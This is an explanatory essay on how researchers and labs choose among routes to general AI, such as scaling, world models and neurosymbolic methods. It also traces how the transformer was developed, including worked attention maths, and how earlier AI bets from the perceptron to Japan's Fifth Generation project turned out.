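# Choosing research directions when the path to general intelligence is unknown

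## What is being decided, and what are the candidate routes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system that can learn and perform the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers are pursuing it through several broad technical approaches. The largest AI companies mostly focus on large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing. Critics think these models lack something essential, though they disagree about what. Nobody has shown which approach will succeed, or that any current one will, but people still have to decide every year where to put their time and money.

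A *route* is a broad technical approach that its supporters expect to lead to general intelligence, such as enlarging language models. A *research direction* is the narrower line of work that a person, team or laboratory takes up, within a route or outside all of them. Someone who spends three years on better memory for language models has chosen a direction and has also bet on a route, perhaps without giving the route much thought.

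### Who has to choose

A researcher usually has a few years to commit and can follow one direction in that time, perhaps two. If a direction fails, much of what she learned pursuing it loses its value.

A laboratory has a computing budget to divide, and it can pursue several research directions if it is willing to give less to the biggest. The safest use of that budget is *scaling*, which means improving a model mainly by adding computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to a method already known to work. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), called scaling "a very low-risk way of investing your resources" in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Companies like scaling because they know they will get something back from buying more data and computation, whereas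 they have no such assurance when they tell researchers to go and come up with something.

SSI has raised $3 billion, and Sutskever argued that this buys more research than it seems to, because larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and building products. Patel objected that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year. Sutskever answered that OpenAI spreads that money over many lines of work.

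A funder can support people who disagree with one another. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, urge funders to do so. They credit this kind of balance with every earlier change of paradigm in AI, and say that US federal money supported the alternatives long before anyone could see which would win. (Most of them are academics, and academics have an interest in federal research money.)

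Nobody decides how the field as a whole divides its effort among routes. That division results from all the other choices, yet it may matter most. A researcher who picks the wrong route loses years of work, but the field loses little as long as someone else picked the right one. Choices that are sensible for each person can therefore still leave the field's effort badly spread.

Economists and computer scientists describe this tension as one between *exploitation*, which is using the option that looks best now, and *exploration*, which is trying options of uncertain value to learn about them. The terms are standard in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) warns that a system that explores too little can keep reinforcing a behaviour that works tolerably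 well and never reach a better one. Exploring lowers performance in the short term, but it is the only way to find out whether something better exists. Jensen and colleagues apply the same two terms to research funding.

### What would count as arriving

People who argue about routes to general intelligence do not always mean the same thing by the term. Jiang and colleagues complain that definitions tend to be vague or impossible to compute, and they offer a relative one. Given a set of tasks and a pass mark, model A is more general than model B if A passes more of the tasks than B does and at least matches B on the other tasks that B passes.

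This is precise, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, and different routes tend to produce such pairs. For example, a language model may pass a thousand tasks that a self-driving taxi's software cannot attempt, but if it drives worse than the taxi, neither system counts as more general.

Others object to the term itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, avoids "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised, as he explained in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Sutskever argues that the term arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and that it overshot, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning on the job. He would rather aim for a mind that can *learn* every job than one that can already do them all. The difference affects the choice of route, because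 a huge store of trained skills counts for much more if the goal is a mind that can already do every job.

### Seven candidate routes

The leading route is to scale language models and add reinforcement learning. Its backers think little is missing except more computation, broader data and longer training. They first train a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. Then they give it tasks, score its answers and reinforce the behaviour that scored well. Anthropic and OpenAI both work this way.

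LeCun thinks that language models are useful for writing code, but that they have no grounding in physical reality and will never reach human-level intelligence. His start-up, AMI Labs, is building *world models*, which learn how an environment changes so that a system can predict the results of its actions. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) argues that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so a system should learn an abstract summary of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and make its predictions within that summary. LeCun's design for this is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Fei-Fei Li's World Labs also works on world models.

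Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, want to build an agent that learns from the results of its own actions and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Language models learn from records of what people have done. The leading route also trains them with reinforcement learning, but engineers prepare the tasks and the scoring in advance, and the learning normally stops before the models reach their users.

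Program synthesis and neurosymbolic systems are meant to address a different worry, that neural networks recognise patterns well but reason unreliably. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, favours systems that search for a short program that fits the examples they are given. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Jensen and colleagues explain that this is hard because the information in a network is spread over a vast number of weights, and researchers have no general method for turning those into discrete symbols and back.

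Two different groups work on brain-inspired and data-efficient learning. One builds neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware and save a good deal of power. The other, which includes Sutskever, thinks that people have some principle of learning that machines lack, and hopes to find it. Sutskever told Patel that he has opinions about what the principle is, but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them.

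Open-ended search takes evolution as its model, and its best-known advocates include Jeff Clune, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. They think AI systems lack a supply of new problems, since a fixed dataset or simulator can only teach what it already contains. Jiang and colleagues, who build on their work, propose an inner loop in which a system learns from its current data and an outer loop that keeps finding new challenges at the edge of what the system can do.

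Finally, researchers could let AI systems find the route. They would not need a theory of what is missing, only a system good enough at machine-learning research to work it out. The large laboratories are best placed to try. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

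### The age of research, and the reply

Sutskever has offered the best-known account of where the field stands among these options. He told Patel that roughly 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results. He called roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when everyone enlarged one recipe because of the language model GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws (regular relations between a model's accuracy and its size, data and computation). Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

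One reason he gave is that the supply of pre-training data is finite. The other is that he doubts a hundred times more scale would transform everything, though he grants that it would make a difference.

Three months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same interviewer nearly the opposite answer (Patel, *Dario Amodei*). He said he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a scalable objective, and two matters of numerical stability. He said that pre-training still delivers gains and that reinforcement learning now scales in the same way, with a model's score on mathematics contests, for example, rising log-linearly with training time.

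That last observation partly supports both sides. With log-linear growth, increasing training from one unit to ten adds about as many points as increasing it from ten to a hundred. The gains continue, as Amodei says, but each one takes ten times as much training as the one before. Whether this counts as "still working" depends on how much money is left and how much more progress is needed.

Neither man disputes that people learn from far less data than models do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by the outlet Transformer, gives driving as the example. Its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation.

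Amodei replies that the comparison is unfair. Evolution gave people a brain full of useful structure, while a language model starts from random numbers, so training has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. He calls the gap a puzzle but guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

Sutskever argues instead that people have a better learning method. He grants that evolution might well explain why people see and walk so easily, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can hardly explain why they learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since neither existed until recently.

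This seems to me the stronger argument about *why* the gap exists, but it does not show that the gap matters.

A company that can pay for enough data and computation can tolerate an inefficient learner, unless some tasks can't be practiced. Amodei gives 90% odds to reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt about the technology itself concerns such tasks, where nobody can easily check the work, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

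The newest evidence, from November 2026, shows that very strong systems have roughly that weakness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. The evaluation group METR found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group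 Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Why the routes are hard to count

The routes are divided into seven only for convenience. Jensen and colleagues list six "research futures", including quantum AI and human-centered AI, and describe their list as neither mutually exclusive nor comprehensive. The outlet Transformer identifies two separable bets within LeCun's programme alone, one on world models and one on reinforcement learning.

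Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are an example of how much the labels matter. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of gains entirely to reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, while OpenAI sorted out problems with pre-training.

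This can be read as a failure of scaling, because the old recipe stalled and a new idea rescued the company, or as a success, because the new idea was to apply large amounts of computation to a different stage of training. Amodei's hypothesis includes reinforcement learning among the objectives that scale, so for him nothing changed. Sutskever said of the same shift that he "wouldn't even call it scaling", but then added that the matter becomes a little ambiguous.

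The definition of scaling given earlier helps somewhat, because it depends on what people knew at the time. The first reasoning model was at least partly a research bet, since nobody had publicly shown that the method would work at that size. Giving its successors ten times more of the same training was scaling. So a single product line can move from research to scaling within a year.

Laboratories also borrow from each other's routes. In July 2025, Jensen and colleagues presented teams of cooperating agents as an alternative to the single large language model. By November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic was claiming that Fable 5.2 had coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce a working prototype of an operating system. Anthropic also claims that the model beats most purpose-built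 robot systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, including on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. These are the company's own figures, and a simulation is simpler than the physical world, but the robot result is still notable because language models are supposed to lack physical skill.

Some proponents of world models have also become more open to language models. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that AMI has begun to present world models as a complement to language models, whereas LeCun used to stress the limits of language models.

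Research groups that use the same label may be making opposite bets. Google DeepMind and AMI are both building "world models", but DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for massive generative models that simulate the world, while AMI's founding argument is that generative methods work badly on real-world data. The label also attracts money. *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, in Financial Express, reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted every company would be using the label within six months to raise funds. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a similar case. It argues that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human insight. Amodei calls his own hypothesis basically the same, even though Sutton is a critic of language models.

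Suppose a future system is accepted as generally intelligent. It is a language model with a JEPA-style component trained on video, and the system keeps learning after its release. Amodei could point to the computation, LeCun to the video component and Sutton to the continued learning, and each could say that his route had won. People may therefore never all agree on whether a bet on "scaling" or "world models" was right. A bet that a particular component will prove necessary, or that a particular method will stop improving by a stated date, can be proved wrong, and is much closer to what a researcher or laboratory has to decide.

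## How did the transformer come about?

In 2016 the best systems for translating text mostly used *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one step at a time. Some researchers at Google suspected that this one component, the recurrence, was unnecessary and tried to build a translation system without it. The architecture they published in 2017, the transformer, now underlies nearly all large language models. People who disagree about how research should be done all like to cite it as an example of their own approach.

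### Why recurrent networks were slow

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read as a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current word: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997.

A recurrent network can't compute its state at word 40 until it has finished word 39, so a 40-word sentence takes 40 steps no matter how many processors are available. Researchers train neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. A chain of small steps leaves much of that capacity idle. Engineers can use more of it by processing many sentences in parallel, but each sentence takes up memory, and long ones soon exhaust it.

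Noam Shazeer, then at Google, worked with LSTMs and found them frustrating for a related reason. In *AI Transformed*, an interview with The Batch, he explained that modern hardware does arithmetic quickly but moves data slowly. When a chip multiplies one vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, it spends 99 percent of the time fetching the matrix from memory. The chip has to process many examples together to use each fetch efficiently, but storing those examples limits both the size of the model and the length of the text.

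Recurrent networks also had difficulty connecting words that were far apart. *Transformer*, a blog post about the new architecture (Uszkoreit, 2017), gives the example of "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network can only determine which kind of bank is meant after processing every word between "bank" and "river", and the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn.

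### Attention as an addition, then as a replacement

Attention began as a fix for a problem in neural machine translation. Translation systems of the time used one network, the *encoder*, to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and another, the *decoder*, to turn that vector into a sentence in the other language. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, since a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

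So researchers kept the encoder's state at every word and used a method called attention. Each time the decoder was about to produce a word, a small extra network scored how relevant each state was. The system turned the scores into weights that added up to one and gave the decoder the weighted average of the states.

They trained systems with and without attention on English–French text for about five days each, then tested them on 3,003 sentences. The system without attention scored 17.82 and the one with it scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a health care worker. The system without attention mistranslated the end of the sentence, writing about a diagnosis that depended on his state of health.

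Attention did not speed up training, because both networks were still recurrent. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) removed the recurrence, though on an easier problem. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote it, would soon start the transformer project. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence mentions thunder and lightning outside and the second describes the weather as sunny. A system can match "sunny" with "thunder and lightning" and detect the conflict without representing the meaning of either sentence as a whole.

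Their model matched words by attention, compared each matched pair separately and added up the results. The basic version ignored word order but still got 86.3% of the standard test right. This equalled the best LSTM-based system, which had 3.4 million parameters to the basic version's 382,000. A second version also applied attention between the words within each sentence, and accuracy rose to 86.8%.

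Neglecting word order led to errors. From a statement that horses pull a carriage with a dog in it, both versions inferred that horses are riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Parikh and colleagues called their approach "trivially parallelizable", meaning that a chip could work on all the words at once, but they limited their conclusions to this task. Translation looked much less promising for such a method, because it depends heavily on word order and the output is a whole sentence.

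A footnote to *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes in unusual detail who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit suggested replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention the team adopted and became involved in nearly everything. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants". Llion Jones tried further variants and was responsible for the first codebase, which Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez then spent long days replacing with a much faster one. All eight worked at Google Brain or Google Research, though Gomez gave the University of Toronto as his affiliation. They listed themselves as equal contributors, in random order.

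### Self-attention with numbers

In self-attention, the words of a sentence attend to one another. The network turns each word's vector into three new vectors, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using weights that it learns in training. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence. It then takes an average of the values, in which the words with the best-matching keys count most. For all the words at once, the calculation is

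$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing so large that the network can no longer learn from small changes in them.

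A simplified example uses only three words from Uszkoreit's sentence about the bank and gives each vector two invented numbers. The first number in each value vector stands for water and the second for money. The query vector for "bank" is (2, 1).

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |
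| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.73 | (3, 0) |

The score for "river" is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and the key, which is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The weighted average of the values is about 2.4 for water and 0.2 for money, so the new vector mostly represents water, whereas the value for "bank" was split evenly between the two meanings.

The basic model of 2017 computed attention with keys of 64 numbers, in eight parallel copies called heads. It had six such layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Because an average doesn't depend on the order of the words, the team also added to each word's vector a pattern of numbers that encoded its position.

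Updating "bank" does not require the updated vector for "river", or vice versa, so a chip can update every word in the same few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well. The decoder can also work this way during training. The correct translation is already available, so the model can predict all of its words at once, while a mask hides the later words from each prediction. After training, the model has to produce a new translation one word at a time.

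Self-attention also takes less arithmetic than recurrence for sentences of ordinary length. By Vaswani and colleagues' count, a self-attention layer needs on the order of $n^2d$ operations for $n$ words and vectors of length $d$, while a recurrent layer needs $nd^2$. With 40 words and vectors of length 512, that comes to about 0.8 million operations for self-attention and 10.5 million for recurrence. The advantage reverses once there are more words than entries in a vector, and at 5,000 words self-attention needs roughly ten times more operations. For very long inputs, the team suggested limiting attention to nearby words.

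### The results of 2017

On English-to-German translation, the larger of the team's two models scored 28.4 BLEU. The best earlier score was 26.36, from an ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) of ConvS2S models, which used convolutional networks to process a small window of neighbouring words at a time. For English-to-French, the paper's abstract gives a score of 41.8, but its results section gives 41.0. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier ensemble, which scored 41.29.

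On one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the larger model took three and a half days to train and the smaller one took 12 hours. The smaller model beat every earlier system on German, with a score of 27.3, but its score of 38.1 on French was below every rival score the team listed.

The larger transformer did not always take less computation to train than earlier models. It took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which was about a fifth of what the best earlier single model had needed for French but more than twice what a single ConvS2S model had needed for German. The smaller transformer is better evidence of efficiency on German, since it beat ConvS2S with about a third of the computation.

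The team also tried the architecture on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With hardly any tuning for the task, it beat all but one of the earlier parsers they compared it with. This was the first real sign that the design was useful beyond translation.

Vaswani and colleagues planned to apply the transformer to images, audio and video, to handle long inputs by restricting attention, and to make text generation less sequential. Two months later Uszkoreit added that work on images and video had begun. These plans were ambitious, but neither account proposed training one model on a huge amount of ordinary text and then using it for nearly everything.

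### The larger uses

In 2018 OpenAI created GPT-1 by training the decoder half of the transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapting it to a range of language tasks with a little further training. A few months later, another team at Google trained the encoder half to fill in missing words, producing BERT. In both cases the expensive training happened once and the resulting model could be adapted to many tasks, an approach called transfer learning.

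Shazeer told The Batch that transfer learning had "very pleasantly surprised" him. OpenAI then built GPT-2 and GPT-3, much larger versions of the same design, and its researchers found that quality kept improving with size. Shazeer estimated that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, which is about 13,000 times what the larger translation model took.

The architecture also spread beyond language, as Devopedia's *Transformer Neural Network Architecture* notes. Advisor Perspectives' *ai superstars that google lost* (2023) describes the transformer's eight inventors watching others turn their ideas into ChatGPT, image generators and the protein-folding system AlphaFold, while the most exciting work happened outside Google's headquarters. This is a little unfair to Google, which built BERT itself and whose sister laboratory DeepMind built AlphaFold. Still, the people who found the transformer's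 most valuable use were mostly not its inventors.

### Was it the freedom?

Llion Jones has given the best-known explanation of why the project succeeded. At the TED AI conference in San Francisco, he called it "very organic, bottom up", VentureBeat reported. It came out of conversations over lunch and scribbles on the office whiteboard. Management did not press the group to work on any particular project or publish a set number of papers, and its members had time to pursue the idea.

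People from two parts of the company joined the project because they liked the idea. Shazeer remembers joining after he heard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention and replied "Heck yeah!" In a footnote, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) credits Uszkoreit with the proposal and mentions no manager or programme.

Jones thinks the field still uses the transformer but has lost the conditions that produced it. He recalled that just before the transformer appeared, researchers were endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains, and he asked how much of that work they would have done had they known it was coming. He argued that the transformer is now so good that it "stopped us from looking for better". On this view, researchers who respond to the paper by refining transformers are repeating the mistake of those who refined recurrent networks until the transformer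 made their work obsolete.

Jones gave this account years after the event, as a co-founder of Sakana AI, a laboratory that recruits people by offering them this sort of freedom. The account may be true, but he has a reason to stress the lunches over the long days of coding. A bigger problem is that nobody has counted the failures. Many other researchers at Google presumably had similar conversations over lunch in 2016, and some must have pursued ideas that came to nothing. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether free exploration often succeeds or this group was lucky.

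### Was it good engineering?

One can also describe the transformer's development as a process in which the team had little freedom. It was working on a well-understood problem, the inability of recurrent networks to use parallel hardware properly. It had a public test scored with a single number, and previous results to beat. It tried many variants and kept what worked.

The paper's experiments show how fine-grained this was. On the development data, the standard model scored 25.8. Replacing its eight attention heads with one lowered the score to 24.9, and removing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the data) lowered it to 24.6. Swapping the hand-designed position patterns for learned ones gave 25.7, so the team concluded that the choice hardly mattered. Without such a sensitive measure, they would have been guessing at each of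 these decisions.

The measure may have helped with the central decision too. At a 2024 event reported by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that the group had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that to everyone's surprise the results improved. This led them to realise that attention was the most important part, a discovery the paper's title refers to. The score let them see the improvement, though someone first had to be curious enough to remove the parts.

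This engineering account explains well how a vague proposal became a working system within a year or so, but it explains less well where the proposal came from. Everyone in machine translation had the same test, and most of them used it to make recurrent networks slightly better. Nor could anyone have learned from BLEU scores that the design would be useful for a chatbot. Jones's account explains who chose the problem and why they were allowed to. I see no conflict between the two accounts, although people who cite the transformer story in arguments about research policy usually cite only one of them.

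### Would someone else have found it?

If similar ideas were already circulating among researchers, the conditions at Google matter less, because another group would have developed the transformer anyway. This argument is fairly strong.

Several groups were already trying to avoid sequential computation. Vaswani and colleagues list three earlier systems with the same goal, ByteNet, ConvS2S and the Extended Neural GPU, all built from convolutional networks. They thank Nal Kalchbrenner, ByteNet's lead author, for his "inspiration". Kaiser, one of Vaswani's co-authors, had worked on the Extended Neural GPU in a 2016 paper on whether a different mechanism could *replace* attention. By early 2017 researchers had also used self-attention for reading comprehension, summarising text and representing sentences, usually alongside a recurrent network.

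Dzmitry Bahdanau, who had introduced attention to translation, takes a similar view of his own contribution. *Pandemonium*, a history of the transformer, quotes him as calling attention "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough". Later writers also tend to treat the next step as obvious. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on translation software, calls testing whether a model could rely mostly on attention "a natural line of investigation". *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey, presents the transformer as a straightforward answer to the bottleneck of sequential processing. I would not give these two accounts much weight, since almost any successful idea looks natural once somebody has explained it.

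Schmidhuber goes much further, arguing that he published a kind of transformer in 1991, now called a fast weight programmer. In these systems, a slow network learns by ordinary training to set the weights of a second, fast network as the input comes in. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this method is formally equivalent to a simplified version of self-attention.

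The core of the equivalence is short. Leave out the softmax, and use the plain product of query and key as the weight. For a query $q$, the output is then

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^T q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\, q = Wq$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of word $i$. The system can build up the matrix $W$ as it reads, by adding the product $v_i k_i^T$ for each new word, and $W$ is just the weight matrix of a small, fast network. With the numbers from the bank example, $W$ has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by the query (2, 1) gives (10, 1), which is also what comes of adding up the three values weighted by their raw scores of 0, 1 and 3.

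This mathematical result holds for *linearised* attention, but the transformer of 2017 kept the softmax. With the softmax, the sum cannot be rearranged in this way, so the model has to store every key and value instead of folding them into one matrix. The difference matters in practice because a matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. Schlag and colleagues derive a limit on the memory capacity of linearised attention.

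In a reply titled *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier accepts that Schmidhuber already wrote of learned "spotlights of attention" in his 1993 extension of the method, but credits the 2017 team with finding the combination that worked on real text: scaled attention, several heads, information about position, normalisation, a training recipe and matrix shapes that suit the hardware. This division of credit seems about right. The 2017 paper cites two works that Schmidhuber co-wrote, one of them on the LSTM, but none of his papers on fast weights. The team's visible sources are Bahdanau's attention and Uszkoreit's earlier model.

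If Schmidhuber is right that the essential idea was in print in 1991, the field spent 26 years on other things, including his own LSTM, before taking it up. That weakens the view that good ideas are bound to be taken up quickly. Slow hardware explains a large part of the delay. That obstacle had largely gone by 2017, which is why the transformer came less than three years after Bahdanau's attention.

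I suspect somebody would have built a translation system from attention alone by about 2020 if the Google group had not, because so many people had the pieces and a reason to combine them. I am less sure that the field would have settled on it. In May 2017 convolutional networks held the best published score on English-to-German translation, and a sensible observer might have expected them to replace recurrence. If attention-only models had arrived two years later, they would have competed with convolutional networks that had two more years of refinement and software.

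### What anyone could have foreseen

The faster training was foreseeable from the structure of the two kinds of layer, because self-attention needs a constant number of sequential steps while recurrence needs one for every word. Parikh and colleagues had pointed out the same advantage a year earlier. It was less clear whether the translations would be as good, but once the code existed, a 12-hour training run on eight GPUs was enough to test a version of the idea. The project was therefore worth trying for modest reasons, and nobody had to believe in general-purpose language models to approve it.

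Gomez said at the 2024 event that the ambition to handle every type of data was there "on day zero", and the name "transformer" and the plans for images and video support his account. But a design that can process any kind of data is still far from one trained model that can do thousands of tasks.

Shazeer had co-written a 2016 paper on the limits of language modelling, and he told The Batch that predicting the next word seemed to him the perfect research problem, because it is simple to state, comes with a huge amount of data and would require full artificial intelligence to solve completely. He had also helped invent the transformer, so he was as well placed as anyone in 2017 to predict what transformers trained on text would become, but transfer learning still surprised him.

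The transformer, the most important step so far towards today's language models, came from researchers who, judging by what they published, were trying to make translation faster and better. Progress of this kind therefore does not have to come from a research programme aimed at general intelligence, and a laboratory that funded only such programmes in 2016 might well have turned this project down. But we cannot infer from one success how often projects that start over lunch succeed, or whether Google would have done better to direct its researchers more firmly.

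## How did earlier bets in AI turn out?

The transformer went from a proposal to a working system in about a year. Neural networks, the broader family of methods, took more than fifty years to gain wide acceptance in the field, and for much of that time most AI researchers thought they were unpromising. People who want laboratories to back unpopular ideas usually cite this history. But some of the large, planned bets that governments and companies have made on AI also succeeded.

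### The perceptron dispute

In July 1958, the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference to announce its support for the perceptron, a learning machine invented by Frank Rosenblatt. A simulated version was shown squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the demonstration showed little, because the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped and so could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size.

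The perceptron's main rival was symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a program to manipulate symbols. Marvin Minsky was the best-known critic of perceptrons. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book proving that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do some simple-looking tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, only what they called an intuitive judgement. David Block, a colleague of the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, replied in a review that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored".

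Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers involved and found that most of them had left the field before the 1969 publication of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for ending early work on neural networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow, at Stanford, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where his learning rule worked well. Rosenblatt carried on, but ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later renamed DARPA), had chosen symbolic AI. A former official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

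The funders had decent reasons for withholding large grants from neural network research. Nobody knew how to train a network with several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. It is harder to defend how completely the field dropped neural networks. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then neural networks, the main competitor, had gone without large American grants for about a decade.

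A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, among them Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work moved into neuroscience and psychology, where researchers didn't have to promise intelligent machines. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues popularised back-propagation, which trains a network of several layers by working backwards from its error to find how much each weight contributed. Olazaran cites one count in which the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. When a speaker at a conference in Utah mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, nobody there recognised Widrow, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

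DARPA also returned to funding neural networks. A study it had commissioned led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved only $33 million for 28 months. Its deputy director of research called the programme a gamble. He said that small networks performed poorly on small problems, and the hope was that large networks would perform well on large ones, though no theory supported this. The largest AI companies are now making roughly the same bet, but it took more than twenty years to work.

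By the late 1990s neural networks were unfashionable again. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a small programme under Hinton, which brought together scattered researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics chips made for video games. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

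CIFAR's small, long-term funding may have changed AI, and its admirers treat the case as proof that such funding can change a field. But Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also had university posts and other grants, and nobody can say how much later AlexNet would have come without CIFAR.

### Two government programmes of the 1980s

While neural networks were out of favour, two governments bet much more on the rival approach. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners believed that intelligent machines would work by logical inference and would need a new kind of computer, with many processors running logic programs in parallel. The project spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years, or about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. Carl Hewitt of MIT dissented, arguing that logic was a poor foundation for large systems whose parts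 hold conflicting information.

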